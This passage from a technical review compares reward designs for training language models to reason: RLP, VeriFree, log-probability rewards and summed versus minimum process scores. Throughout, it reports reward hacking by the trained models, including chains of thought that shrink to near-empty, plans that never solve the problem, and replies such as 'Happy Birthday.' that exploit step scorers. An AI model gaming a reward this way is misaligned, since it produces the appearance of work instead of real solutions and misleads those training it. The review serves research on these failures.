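*RLP* has the most detailed comparisons. One copy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with RLP on a billion tokens of documents, while another continued ordinary pretraining on the same documents. The overall benchmark average rose from 30.3 to 30.9 with ordinary pretraining and to 36.0 with RLP.

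Most of the lead over ordinary pretraining came from multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary pretraining lowered the average on these from 34.5 to 32.0, and RLP raised it to 39.7. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average was 29.2 at the start, 36.9 after ordinary pretraining and 38.1 after RLP. (The paper prints lower mathematics averages because it divides the sum of the five scores by six.)

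The mathematics scores are better evidence about collapse, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer after a summary but can rarely guess the number that solves a word problem. RLP raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 54.2 to 74.5. A model that had started restating the problems instead of solving them could not have made that gain. But ordinary pretraining reached 72.9, so rewarding thoughts accounts for little of the rise.

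RLP uses much more computation per document, because the model writes 16 thoughts each time. The paper estimates that RLP on 170 million tokens uses as much computation as ordinary pretraining on 6 billion. On a collection of reasoning questions, the RLP model still scored higher, with 43.4 against 38.0 for the model pretrained on 6 billion tokens.

The gains were larger in a 12-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. Its overall average was 42.8 with ordinary pretraining and 61.3 with RLP, which used only 250 million tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, it scored 24.2 with ordinary pretraining and 53.1 with RLP. RLP probably didn't teach the model that much science, because it used so little text and scored only one token per document. More likely, the model learned to make better use of what it already knew, or to present its answers in the form the test requires.

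Results from later training support this reading. After both 12-billion-parameter models received the same supervised and final-answer reward training, the RLP model's lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. The RLP model was two points behind on one measure, the average science score over several sampled answers.

Li and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. In a 4-billion-parameter model, RLPT raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20.6% to 27.2%. After the models with and without RLPT were both trained with final-answer rewards, the lead shrank from 6.6 points to 2.3. Li and colleagues compare RLPT with the warm-started model, so their results don't separate the effect of the reward from that of more training. Their training text also included curated mathematics questions and answers, so the gain may not come entirely from ordinary prose.

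Reinforcement Pre-Training reports that accuracy on 200 hard questions rose from 51.2% to 56.3%. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this gain alone is weak evidence. Accuracy also rose on two broader tests, by smaller amounts, from 68.9% to 71.1% and from 36.1% to 39.0%. Further ordinary pretraining on the same text lowered accuracy on the 200 questions to 10.7%. Unlike in RLP's experiment, ordinary training on the extra text damaged the model's reasoning, so the reward for thinking at least helped to preserve it.

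### Which differences the experiments tested

Online sampling, which Foster and colleagues had recommended, is a plausible explanation for these gains after 2024, but it remains a conjecture. Dong and colleagues varied the reward and the prompt. The ablations in *RLP* (tests that vary one part of a method at a time) cover the number of thoughts, their maximum length, the KL penalty, the speed of the copy and the choice of text, but they don't include an offline run.

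The kind of text seems to matter less. RLP on 170 million tokens raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 34.2 to 41.7 with academic papers, 41.6 with mathematics textbooks and 42.1 with web material. The web material was question-and-answer pairs, but the papers and textbooks produced nearly the same gain without that format.

The best evidence on the form of the penalty comes from *RLP*, which trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model separately with a log-probability reward and an exact-match reward, using the same number of scored tokens. The log-probability model averaged 42.9 on the benchmarks, while the exact-match model averaged 35.7, little better than the untrained model's 34. If the log penalty had turned thoughts into summaries and this had hurt benchmark scores, the exact-match model should have scored higher.

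This result is evidence against the simple rule that logarithms cause collapse. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the methods also choose their tokens differently, and an exact-match reward gives no signal when every prediction in a group is wrong. That problem is likely to be worse for a small base model than for the trained reasoner Dong and colleagues started with.

Dong and colleagues also tried three other rewards and found broadly comparable performance. One checks only the first token of the prediction. Another gives a wrong token a small reward equal to its probability under the model, which slightly favours common words over rare ones. The third does the same, but only in groups with at least one right prediction. None of the three scores a wrong prediction below a blank one in a group where some predictions are right, so they don't test the kind of penalty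 that makes summaries advantageous in the two-choice model.

The length of the predicted text could explain why the log penalty did so little harm in RLP. A mistaken thought often has no effect on the prediction of the next token, especially if that token is a comma or a common word. Over a whole sentence or answer, small losses add up. If a misleading thought lowers the probability of each of 20 tokens by a tenth, the sentence's log probability falls by 2.1, which is as much as the correct attempt gained in the bakery example. None of the three papers tests this by applying one reward to texts of different lengths. The nearest test is in RLPT, where Li and colleagues split text into single reasoning steps instead of sentences and saw no clear improvement.

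RLP did not need a KL penalty either. Adding a weak one lowered the overall score by 0.7 to 0.8 points, about as much as the spread between the four copy speeds. The penalties were at most 0.001, far below the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so a stronger one might have had a clearer effect.

RLP also worked from very different starting points. It raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter base model from 60.7 to 65.0. When applied to the 12-billion-parameter model after only a fifth of its pretraining, it raised the GSM8K score from 29.6 to 81.4. So RLP doesn't need a model already trained to reason. But a model that can reach 81% after so little extra training probably had most of the necessary skill already, so its attempts would have been much of the way to break-even.

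The maximum length of a thought had by far the largest effect of any setting.

| Maximum length in tokens | Overall average |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.0 |
| 64 | 11.5 |
| 256 | 14.1 |
| 512 | 24.7 |
| 1,024 | 38.9 |
| 2,048 | 42.2 |
| 4,096 | 42.2 |

Training with a low token limit made the model much worse than not training it, possibly because it learned to stop before it could finish a solution. The table is also evidence against length collapse. If the thoughts had shrunk to a few tokens, as some chains did under the rewards that Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested, raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 would not have added 14 points. But a summary that avoids solving the problem can be as long as the limit allows, so the table doesn't rule out that the thoughts only restated the problem.

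### What the thoughts contain

The benchmark gains rule out a collapse into summaries that spread to the benchmark questions, but only the training thoughts can show whether one occurred on the web documents. The benchmark prompts are questions to answer, while the training prompts are documents to continue. A policy that can distinguish them could restate the text of web pages and still work through word problems.

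*RLP* uses a prompt that asks the model to think about what should come next and adds, "Do not restate the question or add meta commentary", which suggests that its developers expected some restating. The instruction could keep summaries rare at the start of training, when the model most needs practice at attempting the problem. But a base model may follow it poorly, and reward training can weaken its effect if summaries are rewarded. *RLP* reports no ablation that removes the instruction.

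The paper also considers the worry that the trained thoughts might raise the model's confidence without improving its reasoning. It responds that the reward depends on the real next token, and that scores rose on benchmarks with checkable answers. The first point rules out confidence in a wrong continuation. But a summary that makes the right token slightly more likely is also rewarded, so this point doesn't show whether a thought is a summary or an attempt to solve the problem. Neither does the paper's finding that the trained model predicts ordinary text better than the starting model.

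Li and colleagues report that they found diverse reasoning strategies when they examined RLPT's chains qualitatively. This makes a complete collapse into restatement unlikely, but it doesn't show what share of the chains only restate, or whether that share grew during training.

Dong and colleagues counted keywords in 200 thoughts from their trained model and 200 solutions from the starting model. Hypothesizing, which they identified by words such as "probably", was 162% more common in the thoughts, and deduction was 26% more common. But the keywords for deduction include "summarize", so a thought that announced a summary and gave one would count as deductive reasoning. The trained model was also predicting tokens while the starting model was solving problems, so the differences may come more from the task than from the reward.

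The example thoughts in the paper are more informative than the counts. One, about comparing fractions, discusses the passage at length and lists a backslash, a "2" and a full stop as candidates before ending with the prediction "4". The thought is untidy, but it is an attempt because its prediction could be wrong.

Another example uses a geometry solution that breaks off at "Scale the small circle by a factor of". The thought places the two circles on a coordinate line, includes the small circle's radius of 13, and contains 30/13 as a possible factor. It then drops that number, describes the next token as "the next word or symbol", which is true of any text, and gives a space as the answer. The word "space" then repeats, line after line, until the printed example stops.

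The exact-match rule could reward this kind of retreat. If the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, treats the space before a number as a separate token, a lone space is a complete and correct prediction whatever the number is. The model could then earn 1 without working out the factor. In the example, the chain replaces a step that could be wrong with a prediction that is almost certain to be right. But it is also a loop of the kind that *SEER* describes, and a single printed case can't show whether training made such chains more common.

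## Rewarding the log-probability of a reference answer: chains that shrink to ten tokens

*RLP* scored each chain on a single token of text, which may have limited how much reward a misleading chain could lose. Kwiatkowski and colleagues applied the same rewards to reference answers of a few tokens and to answers as long as a proof. Log-probability rewards made the chains of thought shrink and then grow back on the short answers, but on the long answers the chains shrank to about ten tokens and stayed there.

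### Rewards, models and datasets

The experiments used two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, and four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, contain mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. The other two datasets have mostly long answers and about 50,000 training examples each. Alpaca pairs everyday instructions with written responses, and NuminaProof pairs theorems with proofs.

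Four of the rewards start from the probabilities that the model assigns to the reference answer's tokens after its chain, but combine them differently. The last column shows the result for a made-up two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01.

| Reward | How it combines the token probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Multiplies them | 0.009 |
| Log-probability | Adds their logarithms | −4.71 |
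| Average log-probability | Averages their logarithms | −2.36 |
| Average probability | Averages them | 0.455 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested Tang and colleagues' reward, which averages the answer's probability over several chains before taking the logarithm. They compared all these rewards with an outcome reward and with supervised training, in which the model learns to give the reference answer right after the question, with no chain.

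The short-answer runs used groups of 32 rollouts and a KL penalty of 0.001, while the long-answer runs used groups of 4 and no penalty. Group size doesn't explain the different outcomes, because short-answer runs that used groups of 4 instead also ended with chains hundreds of tokens long.

### Short answers: the chains recover

The table shows the results for Llama on MATH. Greedy accuracy is the score when the model always picks its most probable token, and sampled accuracy is the score when it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the reference answer. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

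| | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity | Chain length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 327 |
| Outcome reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 321 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 314 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 299 |
| Supervised, no chain | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 5 |

Under the log-probability rewards, chains became shorter early in training and then recovered, so their final lengths don't show the dip. The probability and outcome rewards didn't cause this early shortening. On DeepScaleR, the log-probability reward produced the longest final chains, which grew from 355 to 437 tokens in Llama and from 218 to 533 in Qwen.

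Recovery mattered for accuracy, since the model trained to answer without a chain solved only 14% of the MATH problems. But it mattered much less for the reward. With its chain, the starting Llama model gave the reference answer an average log probability of −4.21 per token. Log-probability training raised this to −0.79, and supervised training without a chain reached −0.97. About 95% of the improvement was therefore available to a model that did no written reasoning. Across the four combinations of model and short-answer dataset, the share ranged from 86% to 96%. (Part of this improvement probably comes from learning the required answer format.)

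The sampled accuracies suggest why the chains came back. Under the log-probability reward, the model's sampled answers were almost nine points less accurate than its greedy answers, because it spread its probability over several plausible answers. A policy can thus attempt the hard step and still avoid confident mistakes by giving its answer with less certainty. This reduces the penalty for failed attempts, which lowers the break-even success rate. If attempts also succeed more often as training continues, longer chains can start to increase the expected reward again. This account fits the dip and the recovery, but it remains a conjecture because Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not track how often attempts succeeded during the dip.

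### VeriFree and the probability reward

The probability reward comes from VeriFree, which Zhou and colleagues proposed for questions whose answers are hard for a program to check. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, without a KL penalty. The table gives their results on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. The comparison model was trained using a second language model's judgments of whether each answer was right.

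| Parameters | Accuracy before training | With VeriFree | With a judging model | Response length before and after VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 46.9% | 47.0% | 618 → 856 |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.5% | 63.0% | 825 → 1,241 |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 67.2% | 65.9% | 613 → 776 |

On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions, VeriFree raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. Responses also grew longer, except in the smallest model, where they shortened from 997 to 964 tokens. VeriFree still improved mathematics scores when Zhou and colleagues removed all mathematics from the training data, which is further evidence that the models had not just learned to restate.

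These results cover only short answers, because Zhou and colleagues kept questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. Even for short answers, multiplying the token probabilities may not be the best choice. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints results for a 7-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks. VeriFree, which multiplies the token probabilities, raised the model's average score from 40.9% to 49.4%, while a method that averages them raised it to 53.6%.

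Zhou and colleagues argue against log-probability rewards, partly because Tang and colleagues' method had performed worse than outcome rewards. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think the difference arose because the answers were sampled. Their own results support this explanation, since the log-probability reward did worse on sampled answers but not on greedy ones.

### Long answers: the chains disappear

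The long-answer datasets have no simple measure of accuracy, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared perplexity. Each cell below gives the final chain length in tokens, then the perplexity of the reference answer.

| | Starting model | Log-probability | Average probability | Probability | Supervised, no chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474; 3.62 | 9; 3.04 | 9; 3.05 | 470; 3.62 | 5; 3.04 |
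| Qwen, NuminaProof | 226; 3.27 | 5; 2.77 | 10; 2.78 | 225; 3.27 | 5; 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134; 3.85 | 14; 2.56 | 9; 2.59 | 59; 4.84 | 5; 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84; 4.04 | 17; 2.44 | 15; 2.46 | 17; 3.66 | 5; 2.44 |

The lengths include about five tokens of formatting, so Qwen's chains on NuminaProof were practically empty. Training with the log-probability reward also gave almost exactly the same perplexity as supervised training. Once the chain is gone, the update only trains the answer, which is the same as supervised training.

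A further measurement confirms that the remaining tokens did nothing to help predict the answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues calculated the log probability of the reference answer from one chain, then from the average probability over 32 chains. The second figure is higher whenever some chains predict the answer better than others. For Llama on MATH, the figures were −0.79 with one chain and −0.68 with 32, so the choice of chain mattered. On NuminaProof both were −1.1124, so the choice of chain made no measurable difference.

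The probability reward preserved long chains on NuminaProof because it taught the model almost nothing. At the starting model's average log probability of −1.29 per token, a 100-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-56}$. A chain that made the proof a thousand times more probable would still receive almost no reward. For this reason, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) considers log probabilities more practical for long references.

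Probability rewards usually leave chain length unchanged, but on Alpaca, Qwen's chains fell from 84 tokens to 17 and Llama's from 134 to 59. This may be because some of Alpaca's answers are short enough to have a noticeable probability, so those questions would have supplied nearly all of the training signal.

The average-probability column matters more for the explanation. This reward has no logarithm, so a single token that the model considers almost impossible lowers it only a little, as the two-token example showed. Yet the chains collapsed just as far. On long answers, then, collapse does not require the severe penalty that a logarithm places on confident mistakes.

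### Why shorter chains scored better

Kwiatkowski and colleagues looked for the cause in the starting model. They took 100 problems from MATH and 100 from NuminaProof, had Llama write 1,000 chains for each, and measured how chain length correlated with the log probability of the reference answer. On both datasets, longer chains for the same question tended to go with lower log probabilities, so training would have favoured shorter chains from the first update.

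The comparison has to be within a question because each rollout's advantage is relative only to other rollouts for the same question. Pooling all the NuminaProof chains would have hidden the effect, because the pooled correlation was close to zero and slightly positive. With the probability of the answer instead of its logarithm, the average correlation within MATH questions was slightly positive, and the probability reward indeed caused no dip there.

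This is good evidence for what started the shortening. It can't explain why the chains recovered on MATH but not on NuminaProof, because the correlation was negative on both. It also doesn't show what was wrong with the longer chains. They may have contained more mistakes, but they also put more text between the question and the answer, and the model had little training in writing a proof after a chain.

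*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small slip clearly made a better attempt score below a worse one. The task was to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. In one chain, the model worked out that a section had moved, and it restructured the paragraph to fit but left out some section numbers. In another, it gave up. The total log probability of the reference revision was higher after the chain that gave up, mainly because the better chain had made one token of the revision, a "2", less likely.

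This matches the incentive in the two-choice model, although it is a single example chosen to illustrate a problem. The researchers ranked 16 outputs for this task by hand and found that the reward agreed only weakly with their ranking. Most tokens in the reference had about the same probability whatever the chain contained. The researchers estimate that only 2% to 3% of the tokens in long answers depend on the reasoning. The rest add noise, especially on a logarithmic scale, where a mismatch in style can lower a token's log probability from −4 to −25 while its probability hardly changes.

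Their remedy gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies from chain to chain. It also uses probabilities instead of log-probabilities and limits how much very likely or very unlikely tokens can count. In the example, the new reward ranked the working chain first.

### Three ways of keeping the chains long

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three interventions on long answers, including a stronger KL penalty. It kept the chains longer, but the log probability of the reference answers fell as the penalty grew. The longer chains may not have caused this, because a KL penalty limits every change in the model, possibly including its progress at writing the answers.

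They also tried penalising short chains directly, with an extra reward of

$$R_l = r \cdot \min(|z| - l_0,\ 0)$$

where $|z|$ is the length of the chain, $l_0$ is a threshold between 100 and 500 tokens, and $r$ is the price of each missing token. With a threshold of 300, a ten-token chain loses $290r$. They set $r$ by dividing the rise in reward over the first 40 training steps by the fall in chain length over the same steps, so that the penalty roughly cancelled what the model had gained while its chains shrank. Again the chains stayed longer and the predictions got worse. The price may have been too high, since some of that early rise in reward would have come from learning to write the answers.

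The warm start was more successful and restored part of the chains' length without a clear loss in performance, though also without a gain. Before this training, the model predicted the reference answer better straight after the question than after its own chain. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore sampled chains from the starting model and trained it to give the reference answer after them, without training it on the chains themselves. When reward training on NuminaProof began from this model, Llama's chains settled at 100 to 200 tokens, still far below the original 474, and perplexity stayed close to that of supervised training.

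Other reward designs favour longer chains. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes NOVER, a 2025 method that ranks chains by an adjusted perplexity. The adjustment divides the answer's average log probability by $1 + \log|z|$, where $|z|$ is the chain's length in tokens. At an average of −1.11 per token, the adjusted perplexity is 1.40 for a 10-token chain and 1.17 for a 470-token chain. Lower values rank higher, so the longer chain is preferred even though it predicts the answer no better. A separate bonus favours shorter chains, but only when they also improve the prediction. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not test NOVER, so it is unclear whether this adjustment would have prevented the collapse.

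### Costly mistakes, noisy credit or reasoning in the answer

The pattern on short answers fits the explanation that severe penalties for confident mistakes caused the collapse. Only the logarithmic rewards impose such penalties, and only they produced the dip. The pattern on long answers fits less well, since rewarding average probability led to the same collapse.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that long chains may take longer to train because credit assignment gets harder with more tokens. Short chains would improve first, and long ones would catch up later. But they point out that this doesn't explain why log-probability rewards caused a dip on short answers when probability rewards did not, and that it implies penalising short chains should have helped.

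Kao and colleagues provide evidence that the noise is real. As chains grew longer on two multiple-choice tests, the probability of the reference answer predicted less reliably whether a chain had ended in the right answer, and the rewards within each group moved closer together. They also prove that, under certain conditions on how a model's uncertainty changes with length, two long chains of similar length will usually give the reference answer nearly the same probability.

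Nearly equal rewards give only a weak training signal, though, and a weak signal doesn't by itself favour short chains. Something else has to make the chains shorter, such as the negative correlation in the starting model. Kao and colleagues also tested a length penalty that applied when a group's chains were all long and its rewards nearly equal. The penalty worked best after a delay of 160 steps, and applying it from the start lowered scores on three benchmarks by between 4.9 and 8.6 points.

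Kwiatkowski and colleagues' other explanation is that a model can reason while it produces a long answer. Each new token involves another pass through the network's layers, which may carry out some hidden reasoning. An answer of a few tokens allows few such passes, so the model needs a written chain. The researchers propose testing this with datasets whose answers range from short to long, but they have not yet done so.

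A long answer can also replace a chain for a simpler reason. When the training software scores a reference answer, the model predicts each token with all the answer's earlier tokens in its context. If the reference for the bakery problem were a full solution ending in "32 ÷ 4 = 8", the model would already have "32 ÷ 4 =" in its context when it had to predict the 8. The reference would supply the hard steps, so a chain could help only with the first few steps of the solution.

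Even a correct chain can then lower the reward. If the chain proves a theorem by induction and the reference argues by contradiction, the chain makes the reference less likely. A drop of just 0.01 in the average log probability per token lowers the reward for a 300-token proof by 3, as much as a confidently wrong attempt did in the two-choice example. When a correct attempt gets a lower reward than an empty chain, the break-even success rate is above 100%, so the model would not go back to attempting the problem even if it got better at the hard step.

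This explanation fits the long-answer results better than the one based on large penalties for mistakes. It doesn't depend on a logarithm, and it would explain why longer chains never beat supervised training. But the experiments didn't compare correct chains with incorrect ones on NuminaProof, which would be the most direct test.

Tang and colleagues provide the main evidence that chains can help with long answers. They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the same source, and these models predicted unseen proofs better than models given supervised training. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, that training lasted about ten times as long as their own and used larger batches and a lower learning rate. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' training, which used the same type of reward, chains were 14 to 34 tokens long by the end. So the collapse may depend on the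 amount and pace of training as well as on the reward.

Other details may also have mattered. Tang and colleagues used a small KL penalty, which they found helped prevent the format from collapsing, and subtracted 10 from the reward of any response that broke the format. They also gave full weight to the part of the update that trains the answer. When they removed that part, the 70-billion-parameter model's predictions plateaued at a worse level.

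The chains for proofs seem to have been mostly high-level outlines. An outline can be an attempt if it includes a specific step that might fail, such as induction on a particular variable, but it is a summary if it contains only a plan to state the assumptions and derive the result. Better predictions on unseen proofs suggest that the outlines contained something useful, but they can't show which kind was more common.

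### An empty chain is not a summary

Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed chains shrinking to ten tokens, half of them formatting. Chains that short restate nothing, so this is length collapse rather than a direct example of a model learning to summarise. It does support one part of the explanation, that reward training can remove attempts to solve the problem when the known answer is less probable after an attempt than after the alternatives. In these runs, the best available alternative was to write almost nothing.

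Chains naturally shrink when nothing requires them to be long. The question is still in the model's context when it answers, so copying it into the chain adds little information, and every extra token could disturb the prediction. A summary is better than an empty chain only if restating the facts helps the model use them, or if something else in the training puts short chains at a disadvantage.

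Summaries are therefore more likely in the runs with a penalty for short chains. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report the length of those chains and the log probability of the answers, but we can't tell from either figure whether a chain attempts a proof or restates the theorem.

*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a similar case in which, after about 70 steps of GRPO training, responses became drastically shorter and the model resorted to guessing. Rewarding length stopped the shrinking, but the model then produced repetitive nonsense until it reached the length limit. When the reward used a target length, the model wrote coherent filler and then guessed. The paper proposes rewarding length only when the final answer is correct, so that filler before a wrong guess gets no length reward.

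## Adding up step scores: models that plan and never solve

Training with a process reward model requires a rule that turns step scores into credit for tokens. The standard rule, which *DeepSeekMath* used, gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. This works well in a game whose points measure progress. But step scores mostly measure whether a step is correct, and a chain can contain any number of correct steps without getting closer to the answer.

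### Correct steps without end

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added summed step scores to an ordinary outcome reward in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. Their small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training. The outcome reward alone raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions, while the chains grew longer and gained more steps.

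In one example, the model was asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its first five steps were "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". They scored between 0.93 and 0.98, although none of them contains a number or a formula. Later steps, each just an emoji or a word such as "nothing", scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score added to the total. The chain's total was 146.42, whereas a right answer was worth 5, so the outcome reward had little influence.

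Gao and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $r_k$ and removes anything above zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Extra steps then can't raise the total. But an empty chain already gets the best possible total, zero, so only the outcome reward gives the model an incentive to write any steps.

The other correction, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's own score:

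$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = r_k - r_{k+1}$$

The last step gets no process reward, and the step before it keeps its full score. When the training software adds these differences from step $k$ onwards, all the terms cancel except $r_k$. Each step before the last therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, however many steps follow.

With Delta, a model no longer earns more by writing a longer chain of thought, but it can still earn more by avoiding hard steps. Suppose a restatement scores 0.98 and never leads to a right answer, while an attempt at the hard step scores 0.98 if it is right and 0.10 if it is wrong. If a right step always leads to a right answer, which earns an outcome reward of 5, the attempt earns more on average when it succeeds more than 15% of the time. Without the outcome reward, the attempt would have to succeed every time just to match the restatement.

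In the experiment with the small model, accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. On MATH, six models trained with both scored between 0.4 points lower and 0.9 points higher than with the outcome reward alone. So the corrections prevented the damage, but the step scores added little.

### How a sum rewards planning

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced the problem to adding up the step scores and proposed taking their minimum instead, a method they call PURE. Their scorer, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements of single steps, was slightly better than the previous best scorer at finding the first error in a solution on a standard test. A weak scorer is therefore not the obvious explanation for the problem.

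Under the sum rule, the credit for step $t$ in a chain of $n$ steps is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the score of step $i$ and the discount $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight if it is below 1. Under the minimum rule, the credit depends on the worst step, $w$:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

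In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by multiplying each score $r_i$ by a weight proportional to $\exp(-r_i/T)$, so that low scores count most, and then adding up the results as before. The smaller $T$ is, the closer the total comes to the true minimum.

The paper compares the two rules on a real chain of thought from training, in which the model rotates one complex number around another. The model thinks about the problem in the first three steps and carries out the solution, with some mistakes, in the other six. The table shows the credit with $\gamma$ and $T$ both set to 1, before the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

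| Step | Kind | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the approximate minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
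| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum rule raises the probability of every thinking step and lowers the probability of every solving step. Step 4 loses probability despite its score of 0.90, because mistakes follow it. A policy that stopped after step 3 would keep the high scores and avoid the low ones. The approximate minimum lowers the probability of every step, as an outcome reward would after a wrong answer. Its effect is largest at the first mistake.

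Training on the sum produced chains made only of thinking steps. One problem was to find the value of 1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°, which is 12. In seven steps, each with a heading, the model recommended rewriting the terms, combining the constants, looking for relationships between the angles and, in the last step, adding the results. It never gave a final value.

This chain is very close to an evasive summary. It describes future steps instead of restating the question, but it contains no calculation that a teacher could mark wrong. The credit table also shows the proposed cause operating, since the risky steps lose reward while the safe ones gain it. Because each extra safe step brings more reward, adding up the scores also creates an incentive to write more of them, which the two-choice model lacks.

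With the sum rule, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25, whether or not a tenth of the problems also had an outcome reward. By update 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

### What the minimum repairs

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a chain that solves a problem in steps scoring 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 gets 1.1, while a chain that restates the question six times for 0.3 each gets 1.8.

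| Rule | Solved chain | Six restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sum, plus 1 for a right answer | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Minimum, plus 1 for a right answer | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Restating wins under the sum, and each further restatement adds another 0.3. Checking the answer puts the solved chain ahead, but only until the other chain contains eight restatements, which earn 2.4. Under the minimum, the sixth restatement adds nothing and neither would the sixtieth. However, solving the problem adds nothing either. (The approximate minimum, at the setting $T = 0.1$ used in training, gives the solved chain 0.31 and the restatements 0.30.)

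If a failed attempt's worst step scores −0.6, attempting the problem gains nothing when it works and loses 0.9 when it doesn't, so the break-even success rate is 100%. A bonus of 1 for every right answer lowers the break-even rate to 47%. If only a tenth of the problems have known answers and the policy can't identify them, the bonus is worth 0.1 on average, and the break-even rate is 90%.

Under the minimum rule, a model can't raise its reward by adding safe steps, but it can still avoid all risk by writing one safe step and stopping. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore overstates the rule's effect when it credits the rule with stopping models from writing thinking steps without solving the problem.

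Noise in the scores strengthens the incentive to stop early. If the scorer wrongly gives a low score to one correct step in ten, a correct ten-step solution has a 65% chance of at least one low score, compared with 10% for a single step. The minimum score would then usually be lower for the full solution than for a single step, even though every step is correct.

### One huge step and empty replies

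Cheng and colleagues found two more failures that were not caused by summing step scores. In one, the model wrote its whole solution as a single step. They traced this to an early baseline, which subtracted the average step score of the other chains once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and a chain's minimum is 0.3. The chain gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 if it is written as one step, but its opening step gets 0.3 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.2 if it is written as five. The software split steps at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines. Subtracting the same amount from every token, regardless of the number of steps, fixed the bias.

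In the printed example of this failure, the model attempts the problem and gets it wrong. The problem asks for the length of the median to the shortest side of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32. The correct answer is 30, but the chain places the triangle on a grid as though it had a right angle and gets √545. The model still works through the problem, although merging steps hides the structure of that work from the scorer.

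In the other failure, the model wrote nothing or an irrelevant phrase such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a harmless opening can't depend on whether a solution follows. This failure occurred in every run that used step scores alone with the minimum rule. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it began at update 270, when the step-score reward jumped and the share of right answers dropped sharply.

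An empty reply is length collapse rather than summary, but both avoid mistakes in the same way. The minimum rule removed the reward for a long plan, so a very short reply became the safest choice.

### A small share of checked answers

To prevent the empty replies, Cheng and colleagues added an outcome reward on about 800 of their 8,000 training problems. They trained three models with each kind of reward and tested the best saved version of each. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

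| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Outcome reward only | Step scores and 10% checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

All the step-score runs in the table use the minimum rule. They needed about 30% as many updates as the outcome-reward runs to reach a given accuracy on one benchmark. Each score comes from the best saved version of the model, so the middle column shows how good the models were before they started writing empty replies.

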